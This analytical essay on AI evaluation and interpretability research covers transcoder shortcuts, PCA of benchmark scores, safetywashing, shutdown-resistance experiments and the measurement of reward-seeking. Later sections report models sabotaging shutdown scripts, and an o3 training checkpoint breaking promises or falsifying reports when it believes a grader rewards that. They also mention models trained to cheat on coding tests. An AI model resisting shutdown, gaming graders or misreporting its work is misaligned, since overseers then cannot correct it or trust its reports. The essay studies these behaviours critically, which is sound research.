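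None of these scores can detect a shortcut. In the Boolean example, the shortcut has no reconstruction error, so its FVE, replacement score and completeness score are all 1. Agreement on outputs cannot detect a shortcut either. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model chose the same next token as the network 98.7% of the time, and concludes that the quality of the transcoders cannot explain why a certain circuit was absent from the graphs. But the Boolean shortcut agrees with its network 100% of the time, and its graph still lacks the second step.

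Interventions on the original network are a better test. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. They also made the same changes in the network and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. The directions matched slightly less well for larger transcoders.

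Some successful predictions are only weak evidence for a graph. If the graph has an arrow directly from A to B, suppressing A will almost inevitably affect B, because the arrow's strength is computed from the direction A writes to and the direction B reads from. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects come "for free". A more informative test is whether the change in B then affects C and the output as the graph predicts.

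In their study of addition, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which kept the tens digit and changed the last digit to that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The experiment supports the existence of separate routes more strongly than any exact account of what each route computes.

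These tests are also fairly lenient. Researchers usually change several features together and choose the range of layers where the effect is largest. They often have to set features to negative values because setting them to 0 has too little effect. They also freeze attention in both the network and the replacement. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the network attended to it because it followed "Aunt".

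A shortcut may correctly predict the knock-on effects of an intervention and so go undetected. In the first row of the Boolean table, the shortcut's graph predicts that suppressing its one active feature will reduce i to 0. In the network, suppressing that feature means subtracting 1 from both e and g, and the second layer then outputs 0. The prediction is correct even though the graph omits the second step. Changing e alone would reveal the mistake, but the graph has no separate node for e to suggest that test.

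### Whether unfamiliar inputs can settle the question

In an online discussion of the Boolean example, a reader asked Lange and colleagues for inputs on which the replacement model and the network gave very different outputs. The reader suggested numbers other than 1 and −1, arguing that faithfulness is about how well an explanation generalises to unfamiliar inputs.

Lange liked the test but thought faithfulness to the mechanism was a stronger claim. Two networks could multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Their outputs would match on every input, including unfamiliar ones, even though their mechanisms differed. The reader answered that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

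A variant of the shortcut shows that this can happen even in the Boolean network. Let the transcoder keep separate features for e, f, g and h, and compute i directly from the inputs with four more:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

This formula gives the network's value of i for every combination of numbers between −1 and 1, not just for the 16 inputs made up of 1s and −1s. For example, for the input (0.9, −0.9, 0.8, −0.8), the network computes e = 0.8, g = 0.6 and i = 0.4, and the formula gives 3.4 − 3 = 0.4. Outside that range, their values can differ. For (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), the network outputs 1 and the formula gives 0.

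The reader's test would therefore miss this shortcut unless someone tried large enough numbers, and in Lange's multiplication example it would never reveal a difference. Matching outputs can't prove that two mechanisms are the same, although a disagreement on any input proves that they differ. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a circuit and the full network on a single input is very weak evidence that they use the same algorithm.

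A shortcut does no harm to someone who only wants to predict the answers to inputs on which it is accurate. But a developer may want to edit the network, or to check that it carries out an intermediate step. Anyone who relied on the shortcut would expect i to stay the same after an edit to e, but the network would give a different answer.

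## Competing explanations of AI behaviour in safety research

Safety researchers often have to explain the behaviour of a whole AI system without tracing the computation inside it. A high score on a test of truthfulness could come from training in honesty or from greater general ability. A network that blocks its own shutdown could be protecting itself or finishing its assigned task. In each case, both explanations fit the observations but predict different results if someone changed the training or the instructions.

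### Many benchmark scores and one component

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare networks. Networks that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and researchers often summarise this pattern with principal component analysis (PCA). They put the scores in a table with one row per network and one column per benchmark, and usually rescale each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the networks, where the squared weights must add up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

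With K rescaled benchmarks, the total variance is K. If every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component weights them all equally, and its share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 language models from 21 families. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They called the first component general capability because it was roughly an average of all the scores. Within a family of models trained the same way at different sizes, general capability rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9.

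Ruan and colleagues wanted to forecast performance, and they used the components to predict accurately how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using only data from weaker networks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that such components predict performance on complex tasks better than computing power or network size does. Similarly, the rash in the factory example predicted illness better than the solvent did. A developer can decide how much computing power to use, but can raise the first component only by changing something else that raises the scores.

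### Judging safety benchmarks by their correlation with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the first component to judge safety benchmarks. They calculated it from the scores of 26 chat networks on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and it accounted for 70.8% of the variance. This share adds little to what the average correlation between the benchmarks already shows, since that correlation was 0.675, for which the formula above gives 70%. They used each network's value on the component as its capabilities score.

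They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. It was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a network recognises everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. For a test of sycophancy it was −0.67, meaning that more capable networks were more likely to repeat the answer the user preferred. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could improve its results on those by training a larger network and then advertise the improvement as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

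Some safety researchers interpret a benchmark's high correlation with capability as a sign that the benchmark measures capability as an upstream factor. Arithmetic shows that this is correct for the Brier score, a common measure of whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose one network is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. Across chat networks, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

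Most of the other correlations have no such proof behind them. Greater capability may raise a network's TruthfulQA score, but developers with more computing power may also do more safety training. To test a safety method, a researcher can apply it to one network and check whether its TruthfulQA score improves while its capabilities score stays the same. If so, the method has improved something other than general capability, whatever the correlation across networks. Ren and colleagues considered a rule requiring researchers to hold the network constant in this way, but thought people would ignore it once a benchmark became popular. Their advice to report the correlation is sensible as a warning, though a high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is useless for measuring safety.

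### Why a dominant component need not be a single cause

Later studies with newer networks have also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 networks on 10 benchmarks, and calls this strong evidence for a general capability. The result is strong evidence that the scores rise and fall together, but a general capability is only one of several possible reasons.

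Suppose that there are five benchmarks and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. The first component then accounts for 84% of the variance. At least three causal stories would produce these figures:

- A single general ability contributes a variance of 4 to every score, and each benchmark adds independent noise with a variance of 1.
- Each benchmark tests a separate ability. More computing power raises all five abilities and contributes a variance of 4 to each, while unrelated influences contribute a variance of 1.
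- There are thousands of independent small skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 80% of them. Any two benchmarks then have 64% of all the skills in common, which is four fifths of what either one uses.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of the third kind for human test scores in 1916. Suppose a developer improves whatever the maths benchmark draws on. Under the first explanation, all five scores rise equally. Under the second, only the maths score rises. Under the third, the other scores rise by about four fifths as much as the maths score. PCA cannot distinguish the explanations because it uses only the correlations, which are the same in all three.

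*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best values of the first component rose clearly with computing power, while those of the second and third hardly changed. This is good evidence that larger training runs mostly improve networks along one dimension of the scores, but it doesn't favour the first story, since computing power could raise the first component under all three stories. *AI Cartography* (2026) at least treats the single factor as a hypothesis to be compared with others, such as a separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark.

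Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, borrows from research on human intelligence the distinction between a general factor that statistically summarises test scores and one that causes them. For 19 networks with scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Much of this came from newer networks scoring higher on every benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted a linear time trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%.

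The share also varied with the generation of networks, as any variance share would be expected to. On four benchmarks it was 92% for networks released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those released in the next six months, and 64% for those released after that, when developers began to release networks specialised for reasoning. Krakauer suggests that abilities were becoming more specialised. But the last figure comes from only four networks, which can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so even random scores would give the first component at least a third of the variance, and usually much more.

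When Krakauer also removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor, but most of it follows from arithmetic. The first component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each network's average score. Each network's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be about −1/4. The two clearly positive correlations, between advanced maths and graduate-level science (0.59) and between simple maths and programming (0.53), are more informative because the arithmetic does not produce them.

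### A causal diagram of capabilities

Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, tried to recover the causes behind the scores. They used a public leaderboard of 4,576 networks scored on six benchmarks, where the first three principal components accounted for about 76%, 15% and 6% of the variance. Most of these networks had been made by fine-tuning, or further training, one of a few base networks. A strong base network raises all its descendants' scores, and a common cause like this makes correlations misleading. When Jin and colleagues ran PCA separately for the eight most popular base networks, five gave nearly the same components but the other three did not.

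They therefore looked for causes among networks with the same base. Their method assumes that benchmark scores are weighted sums of a few hidden capabilities, with the same weights for every base network. It also assumes that these capabilities affect one another through linear structural equations, with the same causal arrows for every base, though the strengths of the arrows may differ. Data from one base network would fit many different sets of capabilities. Requiring the same weights to work for several bases rules out most of these sets, though some equivalent versions remain.

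The result for four base networks from the Qwen and Llama families was a diagram linking three capabilities. In it, general reasoning affects instruction-following, which in turn affects advanced maths. Jin and colleagues tested the second of these links by fine-tuning three of the base networks on about 500 examples of instruction-following. The networks' scores on difficult maths problems rose.

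That experiment supports the arrow more directly than any analysis of the leaderboard could. A fuller test would also train networks on maths and check that they did not get better at following instructions, since the diagram has no arrow in that direction. Jin and colleagues point out that some of the improvement may come from following the instructions in the maths questions more closely, not from better mathematical reasoning. The first arrow is less well supported, because when they added two more base networks to the analysis, the first capability became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction-following. The link from instruction-following to maths remained.

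### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some networks sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The networks were solving a series of maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the shutdown script, even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. Either self-preservation or an attempt to complete the task could explain this behaviour, because o3 could not finish the maths problems if it was switched off.

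In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers tried to separate these explanations by rewording the instructions in a similar set-up. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to request the problem that would shut it down.

| Condition | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
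| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same priority, with a warning that the network will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

With the same clear priority, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. A strong drive for self-preservation should have made Gemini resist at least sometimes, both when it was about to be wiped and when it had already finished its task. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear priorities were a simpler explanation. The figures are good evidence against a strong survival drive in this set-up, but they cannot rule out a weak one, because even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

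Besides changing the priority, the clearer instructions told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Google DeepMind had noticed that it sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from explaining how to comply. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one, Gemini's written reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle. If a network treats the threat of being wiped as part of a test, its compliance is weak evidence about what it would do under a real threat.

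Palisade had meanwhile tried rewording its own instructions, with less reassuring results. According to *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning networks often still resisted. In its strongest wording, Palisade told them that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wordings in its own set-up and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. It took this as further evidence that small differences in wording matter a great deal. That is fair, but Palisade's strongest wording leaves little ambiguity about priorities, so ambiguity in the ordinary sense can't be the whole explanation.

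Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen networks. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown. The networks were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their general instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Neither explanation predicts this. A drive to survive, for example, gives a network no reason to respond differently to the same instruction in a different place. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the networks could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger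 claim that future systems will do so when the result would be a catastrophe.

A reader of Google DeepMind's post raised a third explanation, that a network might avoid shutdown because staying on helps it finish the task, without valuing its survival for its own sake. Safety researchers call such a goal instrumentally convergent if it would be useful for many different tasks. The reader argued that this reasoning was present all along and that clear instructions outweighed it. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that a network following instructions and trying to complete one assigned task would fully explain the results. The results did not rule out a general tendency toward self-preservation, but they were no longer evidence for one. The reader saw no real difference, since a network that reasons this way about one task could do so about many.

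Google DeepMind's experiments do not settle this disagreement, because moving the shutdown to the end of the task removed both the conflict between the instructions and the practical reason to stay on. A better test would keep the wording the same and vary how much unfinished work the shutdown would interrupt. If resistance rose with the amount of work, that would favour the third explanation over confusion about the instructions.

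### Setting the grader against the developer

Many networks go through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. After this training, a network might do what its developers intend, or it might do whatever it predicts a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of network behave the same way.

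Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what networks believe, meaning the information they act on as true. They fine-tuned networks on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what various authorities preferred but not how AI systems behave. They chose this over putting the grader's preferences in the prompt because a network might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test.

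At first they changed beliefs about one authority at a time, and this failed. A network that they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, read that EU law favoured a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership must favour that style too, and adopted it. They therefore gave each network two opposing beliefs, such as that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while the leadership prefers single ones. A second copy of the network received the same beliefs the other way round. Their measure is

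gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

R₁ is how often the behaviour occurs in the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and R₂ is how often it occurs in the copy that believes the other authority prefers it. A positive gap means the network follows the grader's preferences more than the other authority's.

Suppose the grader's preference shifts the logit by g in its favoured direction, and the other authority's preference shifts it by d in the opposite direction. The two copies then have logits of b + g − d and b − g + d, where b is the part they share, and the gap between them is 2(g − d). Any effect the documents have equally on both copies is part of b and cancels out. But the gap measures only the difference between the two influences, so it is zero if the network ignores both authorities and also if it responds strongly and equally to both.

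The researchers first tried the method on three networks they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the network trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the network, because the original version already favoured the grader and the training had worked less well. This is plausible, since the gap did move towards users, but the exception still makes the check less convincing.

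They then studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results may not apply to the released o3. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed much less in comparisons among users, the leadership and EU law.

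Those other comparisons matter because a growing gap could mean that the leadership's influence was shrinking, not that the grader's was growing. If so, the leadership's influence should also have fallen relative to that of users and EU law. The results therefore suggest that the grader's influence grew, although the increase was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

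The most striking results concern honesty. In one task, the network has to promise a supervisor that it will not use an editing tool it needs to complete its work.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each condition, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A second task, which tempted the network to falsify a report, showed the same pattern. By the end of training, the network's honesty in these tasks depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

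Højmark and colleagues also tested two networks that had learned to cheat on coding tests when trained by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On short programming tasks, the average difference in the grader's favour for one style of code was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the difference rose from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues had not trained these networks, which makes them a fairer test of the method than the three networks they had built for the purpose.

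### What else the documents may have changed

At the early checkpoint, fine-tuning on either set of documents also reduced broken promises to well below the original rate, probably because both sets discussed honesty at length. The 9% for the late checkpoint is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often the original network would break its promise if it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The difference between the two conditions is more trustworthy, because a general reminder about honesty would affect both.

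Other side effects might not cancel out. For example, the documents about the grader could be more believable or memorable than those about the leadership. Højmark and colleagues argue that such differences cannot explain a change between checkpoints, since every checkpoint received the same documents. But a later checkpoint might react more strongly to the same difference. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations of this kind, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better or reason for longer, and found that none accounted for the results. They did not broadly compare the networks' behaviour on unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning, which might have revealed other changes.

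A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. Networks could often state the new facts when asked directly but failed to use them in a task, so a researcher who found no gap would not know whether the network ignored the grader or failed to recall the documents. Future networks might also recognise that someone had planted the beliefs.

Researchers can also test the explanation by changing a network's activations directly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that pushing Claude Fable 5's activations away from a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Such an edit could have its own side effects, but they would probably differ from those of fine-tuning on documents, so agreement between the two methods would be stronger evidence than either alone.

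Neither result shows why a network responds to the grader. It might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid further training that would change its other goals. Both motives would produce the same gap whenever a grader is present. They should lead to different behaviour if the network believes that a grader will score its work but that nobody will use the scores for training or any other decision about it. A network that seeks approval for its own sake would still try to please the grader, whereas one that was only protecting its other goals would have no reason to.
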